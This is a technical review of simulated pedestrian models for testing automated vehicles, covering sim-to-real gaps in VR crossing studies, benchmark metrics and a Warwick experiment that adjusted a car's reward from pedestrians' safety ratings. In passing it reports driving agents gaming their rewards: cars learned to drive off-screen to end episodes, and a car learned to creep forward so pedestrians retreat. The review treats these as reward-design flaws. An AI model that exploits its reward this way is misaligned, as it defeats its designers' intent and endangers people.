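The Aalto pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3% of 10,000 episodes, did not cross in 10.2% and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. CARLA's pedestrian collided in 23.3% of 2,000 episodes. The improvement is large, but a person who crossed four roads a day with a 7.5% chance of a collision each time would be hit about twice a week. The collision rate is partly explained by the cars not yielding, though people also manage to cross in front of drivers who don't yield.

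The 70-metre limit may also contribute. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 5 seconds, while the pedestrian needs almost 12 seconds to walk across four lanes of 3.5 metres each. A car that is out of range when the pedestrian steps off the kerb can therefore arrive before the pedestrian reaches the far lanes. A real person on a straight road would usually see it coming.

The researchers next moved the pedestrian to a map it had not encountered, first without more training and then after some.

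| Outcome | Original map | New map, no extra training | New map, after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Did not cross | 10.2% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| Collided | 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% |

The pedestrian had evidently learned more than the first map's roads. But collisions rose by about a quarter at first, and the extra training removed only part of the increase.

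The researchers also tested whether the simulated pedestrian could adapt to local norms by creating traffic that was lighter, slower and much more likely to yield. After further training, the pedestrian hesitated, ran and stepped back less, and walked more steadily. This would be useful for simulating a city with polite drivers. However, the researchers invented the traffic instead of matching it to a particular place, and the pedestrian adapted only to the cars. In a real city, people may also wait because their neighbours disapprove of jaywalking, which the reward doesn't include.

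Every Aalto pedestrian also walks at the same speed, so the tests again include no slow walkers. The researchers suggest adding differences in age, mobility and attention later.

### Giving the driver limits too

In the Aalto simulation, only the pedestrian has human limits. In the 2025 Leeds model, Wang and colleagues also give the driver human limits, and train driver and pedestrian together to reproduce how people interact. The training by Aryan and colleagues instead aimed to make the car safer.

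The Leeds pedestrian has to choose where to look, because its vision is sharpest at the centre of its gaze. Changing speed takes effort, and once it has started a step it cannot alter its acceleration until the step ends. The driver also sees imperfectly, and the car's acceleration approaches the chosen value gradually:

new acceleration = old acceleration + (chosen acceleration − old acceleration) / w

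When w is 5, each time step closes a fifth of the remaining difference. The value of w and the amount of visual noise vary between simulated drivers, and pedestrians vary in their eyesight and in how much weight they give to effort.

Wang and colleagues compared the model with recordings from a zebra crossing in Leeds. They kept only encounters between one car and one pedestrian with little influence from anyone else, which left 34. They tested four versions of the model and a network trained by behavioural cloning on the same recordings.

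| Model | Average distance from real positions | Distance at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No human limits | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Limits on vision | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Limits on movement | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Both kinds of limit | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

Combining the limits on vision and movement roughly halved the errors. Without limits on movement, pedestrians could dash across without penalty, so they always went first and drivers never had to yield to them. With both kinds of limit, pedestrians also learned to look towards an approaching car, although the reward had no term for looking. The limits on vision made the simulated drivers brake less abruptly, as the real drivers did.

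An average error of 2.87 metres is still most of a lane's width. The model also did poorly when the real car had gone first. In most of these cases, the simulated pedestrian crossed first instead, and when the simulated car did go first, it drove more aggressively than the real one. The simulated driver may have yielded so often because it loses 30 points for failing to yield and gains at most 40 for getting through.

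The researchers fitted the model to the same 34 encounters they tested it on, so they repeated the comparison, holding back a third of the data each time. The five models ranked in the same order as before. The poor result for behavioural cloning is weak evidence about imitation learning in general, because 34 encounters are very few for a method that relies entirely on examples.

### The COMMOTIONS pedestrian

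The third model, COMMOTIONS, is named after the research project that produced it. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*. Its assumptions about noisy vision are similar, but it calculates its choices from psychological theories rather than learning them by trial and error.

A COMMOTIONS pedestrian estimates the car's position and speed, then works out what the driver would gain by going first or second. From this, it predicts what the driver will probably do and how its own next move might change that. It keeps a running total of the evidence for each possible move. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) explains that it changes its motion only when another option has built up a large enough advantage, which keeps it from switching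 between options at every instant.

The model may explain why people hesitate even when a gap is safe. Suppose the woman at the kerb estimates that the car is 4.8 seconds away, but could be wrong by a second in either direction. She doesn't need the extra second if the car is 5.8 seconds away, but if it is 3.8 seconds away, her spare time falls from 2.1 seconds to 1.1. Overestimating the time matters much more than underestimating it, so it makes sense for her to slow down and look again.

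Markkula and colleagues started from five known behaviours of drivers and pedestrians, including this hesitation and drivers stopping short to encourage someone to cross. Only a version of their model that combined all the theories reproduced all five. They then used 7,200 virtual-reality trials to narrow down the versions. In these trials, people tended to cross either early or when a yielding car had almost stopped.

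In the last and strongest test, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times in linked simulators. The model predicted well how timing and zebra crossings affected who went first, although the researchers had not fitted it to these encounters. They had excluded versions of it that tended to stop and never move again. They caution that a quite different theory might explain the same data equally well.

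### Two pedestrians, two controllers

In January 2026, Wang, Dogar and colleagues used the COMMOTIONS pedestrian in vehicle testing. They ran two driving programs with this pedestrian and, separately, with CARLA's own: CARLA's simple rule-based controller and Autoware, an open-source system that detects pedestrians with simulated sensors and plans around them.

The car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared 2 metres from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. Each condition had 20 runs. For COMMOTIONS, these came from five simulated individuals with four runs each.

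| Measure | COMMOTIONS pedestrian | CARLA pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed before the car | About 10% at 6 s, rising to nearly 100% at 18 s | No clear trend; often crossed even at 6 s with CARLA's controller |
| Car braked harder than 2.5 m/s² | Less than 20% of runs at every arrival time; almost never with Autoware | More than 80% of runs at 6 s with CARLA's controller |
| Collisions | None | Several, mostly at 10 to 14 s |

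The gap-acceptance result is the best evidence that the COMMOTIONS pedestrian is more realistic, because people also cross more often when they have more time. The 10% crossing rate at 6 seconds looks low because the pedestrian first had to walk 2 metres to the kerb, which takes about 1.5 seconds, so the gap was really closer to 4.5 seconds.

The collisions with CARLA's pedestrian are odd, because someone who set off at once would have crossed the lane in less than five seconds, well before a car that was 10 seconds away reached them. Developers who blamed the driving policy for these collisions might spend time trying to fix a problem caused by the simulated pedestrian's behaviour.

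A lack of collisions is weaker evidence of realism, since a pedestrian who never crossed would not collide either. Even with no collisions in the 20 runs of a condition, the true collision rate could be as high as 14%. The comparison was also not perfectly matched, because the two kinds of pedestrian did not always start from the same spot. CARLA can place its pedestrian only at certain points on the map.

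### Searching for dangerous encounters

Most encounters with a realistic simulated pedestrian are uneventful, so testing a car on random encounters is inefficient. Developers often use adversarial pedestrians, whose behaviour is designed to cause trouble, and some researchers have trained simulated pedestrians to run into cars. Wang and colleagues instead looked for ordinary behaviour that becomes dangerous when the timing is bad.

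The researchers generated 100 simulated COMMOTIONS pedestrians, who differed in perception, thinking and movement. For each pedestrian, they searched for the arrival time between 6 and 18 seconds that gave the smallest post-encroachment time. They used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from earlier trials how post-encroachment time depends on arrival time and uses that estimate to choose the next arrival time to try. Each pedestrian went through 60 trials with CARLA's controller.

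Eight of the 100 simulated pedestrians had at least one encounter in which the post-encroachment time fell below 1.5 seconds. These encounters usually began with the car 6 to 10 seconds away. Even then, the same pedestrian at the same arrival time was in danger in only some runs, because the model's perception and decisions vary between them. A car could therefore pass a test with a given pedestrian and fail when the test is repeated.

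### Tuning the braking distance

The researchers then used these eight cases to adjust CARLA's controller. They changed only the distance at which the car makes an emergency stop for a pedestrian, within a range of 4 to 25 metres. The best value was the one that delayed the car least while keeping every post-encroachment time at 1.5 seconds or more and all braking at or below 2.5 m/s².

For comparison, they repeated the tuning on eight randomly chosen COMMOTIONS encounters and on eight encounters with an exaggerated jaywalker, who could suddenly dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. They tested every version of the car on the same 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at the worst arrival time found in the search.

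| Car | Mean post-encroachment time | Smallest | Hard braking | Average time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on dangerous COMMOTIONS cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random COMMOTIONS cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the dangerous cases kept every encounter above the 1.5-second limit and greatly reduced hard braking. Tuning on random cases gave a smoother ride but left some encounters below the limit. Tuning on the jaywalker also met the limit, but the car braked hard more than twice as often as the one tuned on dangerous human-like cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning on the jaywalker made the car too cautious.

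The difference in hard braking supports them, but the difference in delay hardly matters. The car tuned on the jaywalker lost 0.2 seconds more per encounter, or 4 seconds over 20 encounters. The test also favoured the first method, because the 100 test cases included the eight it had been tuned on. A fairer comparison would use 100 new individuals.

More seriously, the score counts the car's delay but not the pedestrian's. A car can satisfy both limits and lose no time by going first, as long as the pedestrian crosses several seconds later. Stopping from 30 km/h and pulling away again typically adds at least 3 seconds. Tuning made the car's braking safer and smoother, but the car lost only 0.05 seconds on average, so it probably stopped for no more than one or two of the 100 pedestrians, even though they had priority at the zebra crossing.

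### One pedestrian at one crossing

The vehicle tests covered only one pedestrian and one car at a single crossing. A pedestrian in a group may follow a bolder companion, and a parked van may hide them both. None of the three models covers groups, eye contact or gestures. Wang and colleagues tested only two controllers and changed only one setting in one of them. Neither controller was a learned policy or a commercial system.

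Most of the evidence that these simulated pedestrians cross as people do is that they reproduce effects already known from experiments. A realistic model must do this, but researchers knew the effects when they chose the model's limits and rewards, and could revise it if an effect failed to appear. The COMMOTIONS linked-simulator test is more demanding because the outcomes were new to the model, though the situation was still familiar.

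The Aalto researchers also did not test how their simulated pedestrian responds to a car that creeps forward, as a car trained on it might learn to do. The pedestrian can step back, and its penalties for closeness and collisions encourage this, but nobody knows whether most real people would retreat or only a few. To find out, researchers would have to show people the car's learned manoeuvres as well as the vehicle approaches used to build the simulated pedestrian.

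## Comparisons of simulated and real encounters

A driving policy that works in simulation can fail on the street because the simulator reproduces sensors or vehicle physics inaccurately. For example, the simulated camera images may lack glare, or the simulated brakes may grip too well. Engineers call this the reality gap. Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022), in *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator*, distinguish it from simulators' lack of knowledge about how real road users behave. Even with perfect images and brakes, there would still be a social simulation-to-real gap, the difference between how simulated and real people respond to the same vehicle behaviour.

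Because of this gap, creeping could be the wrong choice around real pedestrians for the car that learned it in simulation. Creeping improved the car's score because 60% of simulated pedestrians stepped back. If only 15% of real pedestrians did so, the car would lose an average of 4.1 points by creeping, compared with 3.7 by staying still. Creeping would then lose time as well as frighten people.

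The gap has four parts.

| Part of the gap | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated people decide differently from real people | CARLA's pedestrian does not treat early braking as a sign of yielding |
| Volunteers in a headset behave differently from people on a road | A volunteer steps out because a virtual car cannot hurt her |
| The simulated mix of people and places is wrong | Every simulated pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s, while the man with the stick walks at 0.8 m/s |
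| People change their behaviour once the policy is deployed | Residents learn that the car always stops, and step out sooner |

These errors can also build on each other. Researchers who base a simulated pedestrian on headset experiments may build the headset's distortions into it.

### One crosswalk, real and virtual

*Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compares the same encounters at a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain and in a virtual copy of it. The 18 participants were aged 24 to 62, and half had never used a headset. Each waited with their back to the road and turned around when the car was about 40 metres away. They took two or three steps to see past parked vehicles and plants, then crossed when they chose.

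The real car drove itself, with a backup driver and a supervisor on board. It approached at 30 km/h and braked at 0.9 or 1.8 m/s² until it stopped at the crosswalk. At the gentler rate it needed about 39 metres to stop, so it began braking roughly when the participant turned around. At the harder rate it needed 19 metres, so it held its speed for about 2.5 seconds longer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of braking early from the effect of braking gently, and Tian and colleagues' study had the same problem.

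In two of the four test encounters, a light strip on the front of the car turned from red to green when the car had covered 30% of its braking distance. The researchers measured how far away the car was when participants decided to cross, how long they looked at it and how they walked. Participants also rated how safe they felt, how aggressively the car braked and whether the light made them more confident.

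| Result | Real crosswalk | Virtual crosswalk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People decided to cross when the car was farther away if it braked gently | Yes | Yes |
| They did so if the light was on | Only with gentle braking | With gentle and hard braking |
| They felt safer with the light on | Yes | Yes |
| They felt safer when the car braked gently | Yes | Only with the light on |

With the light off, people decided to cross when the car was farther away in the real encounter than in virtual reality, and they tended to feel safer. With the light on, neither difference was clear. In virtual reality, people also walked slightly more slowly and looked at the car for longer while crossing.

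The car's motion seems to have mattered more on the real road, and the light more in virtual reality. A company testing a display only in a headset could therefore overrate it. One reason may be that the virtual light was more conspicuous, and the researchers suggest adjusting its brightness. The virtual car's motion was also harder to read. The simulator showed only 15 to 20 frames per second, so a car at 30 km/h jumped about half a metre between frames. In *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (2023), an earlier evaluation of the virtual crosswalk, Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues reported that the car's dynamics did not help people anticipate where it would stop. They planned to make the car's nose dip when it braked, a cue that helped people in other experiments.

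The 2024 study combines four measures into a "certainty" that people were more cautious in virtual reality. With the light off, this was 99.9% for gentle braking and 99.7% for hard braking, compared with 72.5% and 26.4% with the light on. The light-off figures probably overstate the evidence, because the method assumes that the measures are independent. When someone takes longer to decide, the car is usually closer by the time they do, so two of the measures partly repeat each other. A high certainty also doesn't mean that the difference is large.

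### Bolder or more cautious in a headset

Other researchers disagree about whether virtual reality makes people more cautious. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) compared crossing decisions on a test track, in a room with screens for walls, and in a headset, with 30 different people in each. Two cars approached at 30 or 50 km/h with a gap of 1 to 5 seconds between them, and participants stepped forward if they would cross. They accepted 47.5% of gaps on the track, 45.0% in the room and 36.0% in the headset. For medium gaps, they stepped forward about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds later in the two simulators than on the track.

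In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020), 30 participants faced an approaching vehicle in reality and in a virtual reality headset, and stepped back when they thought it was no longer safe to cross. Schneider and colleagues report that participants stepped back when the vehicle was 2.8 seconds away in reality, but about 2 seconds away in the headset.

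Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality may be slower to commit to any decision. A delay looks like caution when the task is to step forward and like recklessness when the task is to step back. If so, developers cannot correct headset data with a single adjustment, such as assuming that everyone is 20% bolder outdoors.

Both studies also raise doubts about the finding that people accept shorter gaps from faster cars. Feldstein and Dyszak found that people relied on the vehicle's time to arrival in reality, but on its distance in the headset. Schneider and colleagues found that higher speed significantly increased gap acceptance in both simulators but not on the track. However, the track estimate was in the same direction and was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

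The preference for gaps in front of faster cars may therefore be partly an effect of virtual reality. That would help explain why several street studies found the opposite, and it would weaken the case for the simulated pedestrians from Leeds and Aalto, whose designers counted this preference as a sign of realism.

Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, had participants experience equivalent real and virtual environments. Schneider and colleagues report that fewer people intended to cross in the virtual one. The results were more reassuring in *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, where Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2020) found no statistically significant difference in intention to cross, distance estimates or perceived risk. There could still be differences large enough to matter for how a car should drive. Speed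 estimates did differ, and the researchers recommended virtual reality only for vehicle speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h).

*Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023) compared crossings in virtual reality with real ones at a mid-block location. The median accepted gap was 8.05 seconds on the street and 8.20 seconds in virtual reality, and walking speeds did not differ significantly either. But an 8-second gap is easy to accept on a narrow road, because it would leave a pedestrian more than five seconds to spare after crossing one lane. People might therefore agree about an 8-second gap and still differ over a 4-second one.

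*Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023) also concludes that virtual reality produces realistic responses, based on a test with 62 users and a survey of 290 people. This evidence is useful, but behaviour that looks natural to an observer can still differ from what the same person would do on a real road.

### The wrong people in the wrong place

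Headset studies of young adults may not generalise to older people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, asked 179 people of various ages to walk and run across a real road and virtual versions of it. Limb angles were similar in the real and virtual crossings, but speed, stride length and the straightness of people's paths differed. In the more spacious virtual setting, people strayed farther from a straight line the older they were and the faster they moved. The researchers recommend limiting virtual walks to about 2.8 metres, less than the width of a 3.5-metre lane.

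*Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* found the same broad tendencies in virtual reality and in a field test, but participants behaved more safely in virtual reality. A car developed with virtual reality data might therefore overestimate how careful older pedestrians are.

Circumstances also affect pedestrians' decisions. In *Over time and under pressure*, a virtual-reality study, people under time pressure decided about 47% faster and looked at the automated vehicle 91% less. A simulation based on volunteers who were not in a hurry would not capture this effect. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) varies what virtual bystanders do while the participant decides whether to cross, because people may follow others into the road, and may do so more in some places than in others.

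Developers can correct some errors in the mix of simulated pedestrians by weighting each group differently. Suppose a car gives 95% of ordinary walkers enough time to cross but only 40% of slow walkers. If 2% of simulated pedestrians are slow, the car scores 94%. Outside a clinic where 30% are slow, it would score 79%. The developer can calculate the clinic score from the same simulation, but only if it includes slow walkers.

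### Scoring simulated traffic

Researchers can also check simulated people against recordings of real traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public benchmark for this. A simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds (*UniMM*, 2025). The benchmark then compares nine features of these versions with the recording.

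| Group | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Movement | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions |
| Map | Distance to the road edge, leaving the road |

According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the benchmark uses the simulated versions to estimate how likely the recorded behaviour was. For example, if the real pedestrian walked at 1.3 m/s and the simulated pedestrian walked at about that speed in 8 of the 32 versions, the estimated probability of that speed is roughly 25%. The benchmark combines the features into a score from 0 to 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more because they are critical to safety.

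If half of real pedestrians would cross in a situation and half would wait, even a perfect simulator would give the recorded choice a probability of only 50%. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the simulation is 75% realistic.

None of the nine features is specific to pedestrians, so the overall score does not show how realistic the simulated pedestrians are. In a scene with 30 cars and one pedestrian, all weighted equally, a simulator could get the pedestrian completely wrong and lose only about 3% of the available score.

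The 2023 winner, *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.517. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 benchmark for SUMO, an established simulator that relies on hand-built traffic models. SUMO would be unlikely to beat the earlier winner by this much on the same scale, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

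*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives more recent scores. In self-play, the software learns by driving among copies of itself.

| Method | Realism score |
| --- | --- |
| Self-play alone | 0.68 |
| Self-play kept closer to human driving | 0.725 |
| SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human data | 0.755 |

These scores come from one comparison in June 2026, and other entries may have scored higher. SMART was the most realistic of the three by this measure, but it had a worse collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks. A developer therefore cannot use the overall score alone to choose a simulator for safety tests.

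Montali and colleagues want simulated road users to respond to anything an automated vehicle might do, but a recording shows only how people responded to what the vehicle did. If the recorded car stopped 10 metres short of a pedestrian, the benchmark cannot show how the pedestrian would have responded had the car crept forward.

### When half a metre matters

Many researchers use a simpler measure, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions. This measure can give the wrong behaviour a better score. Suppose a recording shows a woman waiting 30 centimetres from the lane while a car goes past.

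| Simulated woman | Position error | Effect on the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps forward half a metre and stands in the lane | 0.5 m | It has to brake or steer around her |
| Waits one metre farther along the kerb | 1.0 m | It can continue |

The woman who steps out has half the position error, but only the one who waits makes the same decision as the real woman.

The problem is worse when researchers count only the best of several simulated versions, as the common measure minADE does. If the woman steps out in 31 of 32 versions and waits exactly as recorded in the other, the minADE is zero. A likelihood-based measure would give waiting a probability of only about 3%. *Multiverse Transformer* points out that the entry with the lowest minADE in the 2023 Waymo challenge did not have the highest realism score.

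*Beyond RMSE* (2022) tested whether learned models reproduce human behaviour that root mean square error (RMSE), an average measure of prediction error, can hide. The researchers identified several ways in which drivers interact on highways, confirmed them in recordings, and looked for them in the predictions of three models trained on those recordings. The models reproduced the tendency for the car in front to go first at a merge. They reproduced courtesy lane changes, where a driver moves over to help someone else, less well, and RMSE did not reveal this.

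The study did not include pedestrians, but researchers could use the same method to study encounters at a kerb. For example, they could check whether simulated people wave a car on or step back when it creeps forward.

### After people get used to the car

Even a simulator that matches today's pedestrians perfectly could become inaccurate after automated vehicles are deployed. In *Over time and under pressure*, participants started crossing 31% earlier in their second session than in their first, and looked at the automated vehicle 59% less. They may have been getting used to the headset as well as the vehicle, but people who meet the same car every day could change in a similar way.

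A rough example shows why better recordings cannot solve this. Suppose 10% of pedestrians step out in front of a car that never yields, and the share rises by 5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in how often cars yield. Human drivers on a street yield 20% of the time, so 20% of pedestrians step out. A developer records them accurately and trains a car that yields 80% of the time. Once residents learn how often the car yields, 50% step out, compared with 20% in the recordings.

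The developer then records the new behaviour and retrains the car. To avoid constant stops, the retrained car yields only 40% of the time, and the share of pedestrians who step out falls to 30%. Each set of recordings accurately showed how people behaved around the previous car, and more cameras would only measure that behaviour more precisely.

The car and the pedestrians might eventually settle into a stable pattern of behaviour, but people might not find it acceptable. Training simulated pedestrians alongside the car, as Aryan and colleagues did, could help developers anticipate how behaviour will change, if the simulated pedestrians learn about as quickly as real people do.

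### What a direct test would need

A direct comparison would run the same version of a driving policy in simulation and on the street. Researchers would match the road, the car's starting speed and distance, and the pedestrian's task, then let the car respond freely. Pedestrians would rate the car's behaviour in both settings. Simulated pedestrians cannot report how they feel, so the virtual encounters would need real people wearing headsets.

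Comparing the simulated pedestrians with the headset volunteers would show how well the simulated ones make decisions. To find out how the headset changes the volunteers' behaviour, the researchers would need to test the same people in the headset and on the street. They would also need to recruit slow walkers, test at several kinds of crossing, and test again after the car had been in service for some months.

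Adding a second policy would help, because developers often use simulation to choose between versions. If the headset lowered every rating by one point, the scores would be wrong but the better policy would still score higher.

The test would also need more people than the Alcalá study. With 18 people taking part in both settings, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, they would need about 90 people.

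Safety concerns make it difficult to compare simulated encounters with real ones. Qi and Menozzi (2023) note in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* that most field studies with automated vehicles did not let people physically cross, and instead had them signal their decision, for example with a gesture. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) adds that scenes with several road users are complex and potentially dangerous to reproduce in reality. Researchers may also be unable to test the most assertive policies on a street, although those are the most likely to frighten people.

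None of the studies described here meets all these conditions. Martín Serrano and colleagues came closest, because people physically crossed in matched encounters and rated the car in both settings. But the car followed one of two fixed braking profiles and stopped in every test encounter, so they did not test a learned policy or its response to a pedestrian who hesitated.

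## An experiment that fed pedestrians' ratings into the reward

Developers can ask pedestrians for their opinion while a car is still learning, and not only once it is finished. In 2024, Richard Fox and colleagues at the University of Warwick published an experiment in which people rated a simulated car and their ratings determined which version of it they met next. (He is not the Fox who developed Sequential Chicken.)

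The experiment grew out of a survey in which Fox asked 136 people about the behaviour and safety of a car trained in another simulator. Some versions of the car lost reward for being close to the pedestrian. Fox then planned to let participants control the pedestrian, partly to find out whether they would exploit a cautious car and whether they would act as they said they would.

### A car in a simple game

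The Warwick researchers built a two-dimensional video game. The participant sees a road from above and uses the keyboard to move a pedestrian across it while a car drives past. The screen is 640 by 480 pixels. At each time step the car can stay where it is or move one, two or three pixels in any of eight directions, for 25 possible actions. The pedestrian can move at most two pixels per step.

The car's software receives the positions of the car, the pedestrian and the goal. The car can stop instantly from full speed or jump sideways, so the game lacks many of the cues people use to predict what a real car will do, such as gradual braking and the front dipping as it slows.

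The driving policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward the car will collect if it takes a given action now and the best actions afterwards. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the algorithm moves each estimate towards the reward the car just received plus the highest estimate for its new position. It usually discounts later rewards a little.

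The reward for each step has three terms:

r = v/v_max + (1 − δ/δ_max) + (1 − Δ/2π) − 3

Here v is the car's speed, δ is its distance from the goal and Δ is how far it has just turned, in radians. Each term is at most 1, so no ordinary step scores above zero. A collision ends the drive with an infinite penalty, and reaching the goal adds a bonus that brings the score of the most direct drive up to zero. The table shows the one-step scores of a car halfway to its goal.

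| What the car does | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Drives straight on at full speed | −0.5 |
| Turns 45° at full speed | −0.625 |
| Drives straight on at a third of full speed | −1.17 |
| Stands still | −1.5 |

This reward favours swerving around a pedestrian over waiting for her. A swerve takes about four 45° turns, for which the car loses half a point in total, plus a penalty for any extra distance. If it waits, it loses 1.5 points for every step. The formula does not account for how close the car comes to her, although Fox's earlier survey included a penalty for that.

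At first the cars learned to drive off the screen, because this ended the drive and stopped the loss of points. Rewarding an early end to the drive is a classic flaw in reward design, and Knox and colleagues had published eight simple checks for flaws in driving rewards three years earlier. The researchers blocked the actions that led off the screen but did not change the reward.

The researchers trained the car for 1.5 million drives with a pedestrian who moved somewhat randomly while crossing its path. They also trained a second car on a fixed reward, which was the same at every step except that it dropped slightly when the car left the road. The second car took much longer to learn the way to its goal.

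### From a safety rating to a different car

After each encounter, participants rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering, each from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe). The software converted each rating into one of five settings.

| Rating | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| −3 or −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 |
| +2 or +3 | +2 |

Three terms with five settings each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The researchers had trained a car for every combination in advance, because participants would not wait in the laboratory while a network retrained. The ratings therefore selected one of these cars, and the car learned nothing during the experiment.

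Each setting changes an exponent on its term of the reward. The researchers intended a high rating to raise the reward for what the car was already doing, and a low rating to lower it so that the car would try something else.

Suppose a student meets the baseline car, with all three settings at zero. It drifts up the screen, turns back and passes her. She rates its speed 0, its position −1 and its steering −2, then says whether she thinks a person or a computer was driving. Without telling her that anything has changed, the software loads the car trained with her ratings as its settings. This car drives straighter in the second trial, and she rates it 0, 0 and −1. For the third trial, the software loads the car trained with settings of 0, 0 and −1.

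The published conversion uses only the latest rating, so if the pedestrian had given the baseline car +3 on everything, the software would have replaced it even though she liked it. She would have met the same car again only if she had rated it neutral.

A low rating also does not show what is wrong. A car's speed can seem unsafe because it is too fast or because the car keeps hesitating, and these faults need opposite corrections.

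### The exponent of zero

The published reward formula contains a mistake. According to the text, a setting of zero restores the original reward, but the formula raises each term to the power of its setting, so the setting that restores it is 1. With all three settings at zero, every ordinary step would score 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1.

Negative exponents are worse. A car at a third of full speed has a speed term of 1/3, and raising this to the power of −1 gives 3. At full speed the result is only 1, so the car would get more reward for driving slowly.

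The researchers probably did not train the baseline car this way. If every step had scored zero, the car would have had little reason to head for the goal, yet it learned to do so faster than the car with the fixed reward. The text also describes curves that bend one way for positive ratings and the other way for negative ones. Exponents of ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, which are 2 raised to the power of the setting, would fit that description, but this is a guess that can only be checked against the code.

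Both versions have the same steering problem, visible in the steering term's contribution when a car turns by 45°. This term is always 0 for a car driving straight.

| Steering rating | Formula as published | Exponents from ¼ to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 or −3 | +0.31 | −0.03 |
| −1 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| +1 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| +2 or +3 | −0.23 | −0.41 |

In either version, when a student rates the steering as unsafe, the car's reward for driving straight goes down. Unless the code reverses the sign, the ratings changed the steering reward in the wrong direction. A low rating may be meant only to make the car try different steering, but that steering would not necessarily be safer.

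### What 124 students thought

The participants were 124 Warwick students, who received course credit for a session of up to half an hour. Each completed 50 trials of 10 to 25 seconds, in five blocks of ten. Every block began with the baseline car to give a consistent point of comparison. In the seventh trial of each block, students met either the car with the fixed reward or one that a researcher had controlled. The car's colour was chosen at random from eight, in case people thought red cars drove dangerously, but colour made no difference to the ratings.

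The median rating for speed started at 0 and stayed there. The median ratings for position and steering both started at −1, improved immediately after the first trial, and then levelled off. The next table gives medians for the average of the three ratings.

| Car | Median |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline car, at the start | −1.33 |
| Car chosen by ratings, after ten trials | −0.66 |
| Car with the fixed reward | −0.33 |
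| All learned cars | −0.67 |
| Cars under a researcher's control | +1.67 |

The improvement over the first ten trials was statistically significant, but the cars went only from clearly unsafe to slightly unsafe. Human driving was rated much safer, largely because the researchers deliberately stopped training before the learned policies had settled. Many cars came close to their goal and then wandered away from it. When driving from right to left, they typically covered about three-quarters of the route before their movements began to look random.

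Students gave poor steering ratings to cars that often made large turns, and poor position ratings to cars that strayed from an efficient path, especially early on. Their speed ratings reflected speed less closely, with very low ones typically going to cars that did not head for their goal and very high ones to cars that barely left the direct path. A student who disliked the car's wandering could therefore lower its speed rating too, and the software would adjust the wrong term.

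Students also disagreed about whether a well-driven car was automated or driven by a human. In an earlier experiment, most people had associated better driving with automation.

### Two tests with the same result

The article reports the same result (Z = −4.27, p = 0.0000194) for the comparison between the cars with the adjustable reward and the car with the fixed reward, and for the comparison between learned and human driving. Two separate comparisons are very unlikely to match to every digit, so one result is probably a copying error.

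The error is probably in the comparison with human driving, for which the article also gives Z = 20 from a one-sided test. One-sided and two-sided tests of the same data should give the same Z, apart from its sign. The larger figure seems more likely, because a rough calculation with a gap of 2.3 points, 124 people and a standard deviation of about 0.9 gives a Z close to 20.

If −4.27 belongs to the other comparison, it counts against the method. The car with the fixed reward had the higher median, so students seem to have preferred it to the cars whose reward followed their ratings. The article describes this difference as significant and then concludes that students saw no discernible difference between the two. Students may have preferred the fixed-reward car because only its reward penalised leaving the road.

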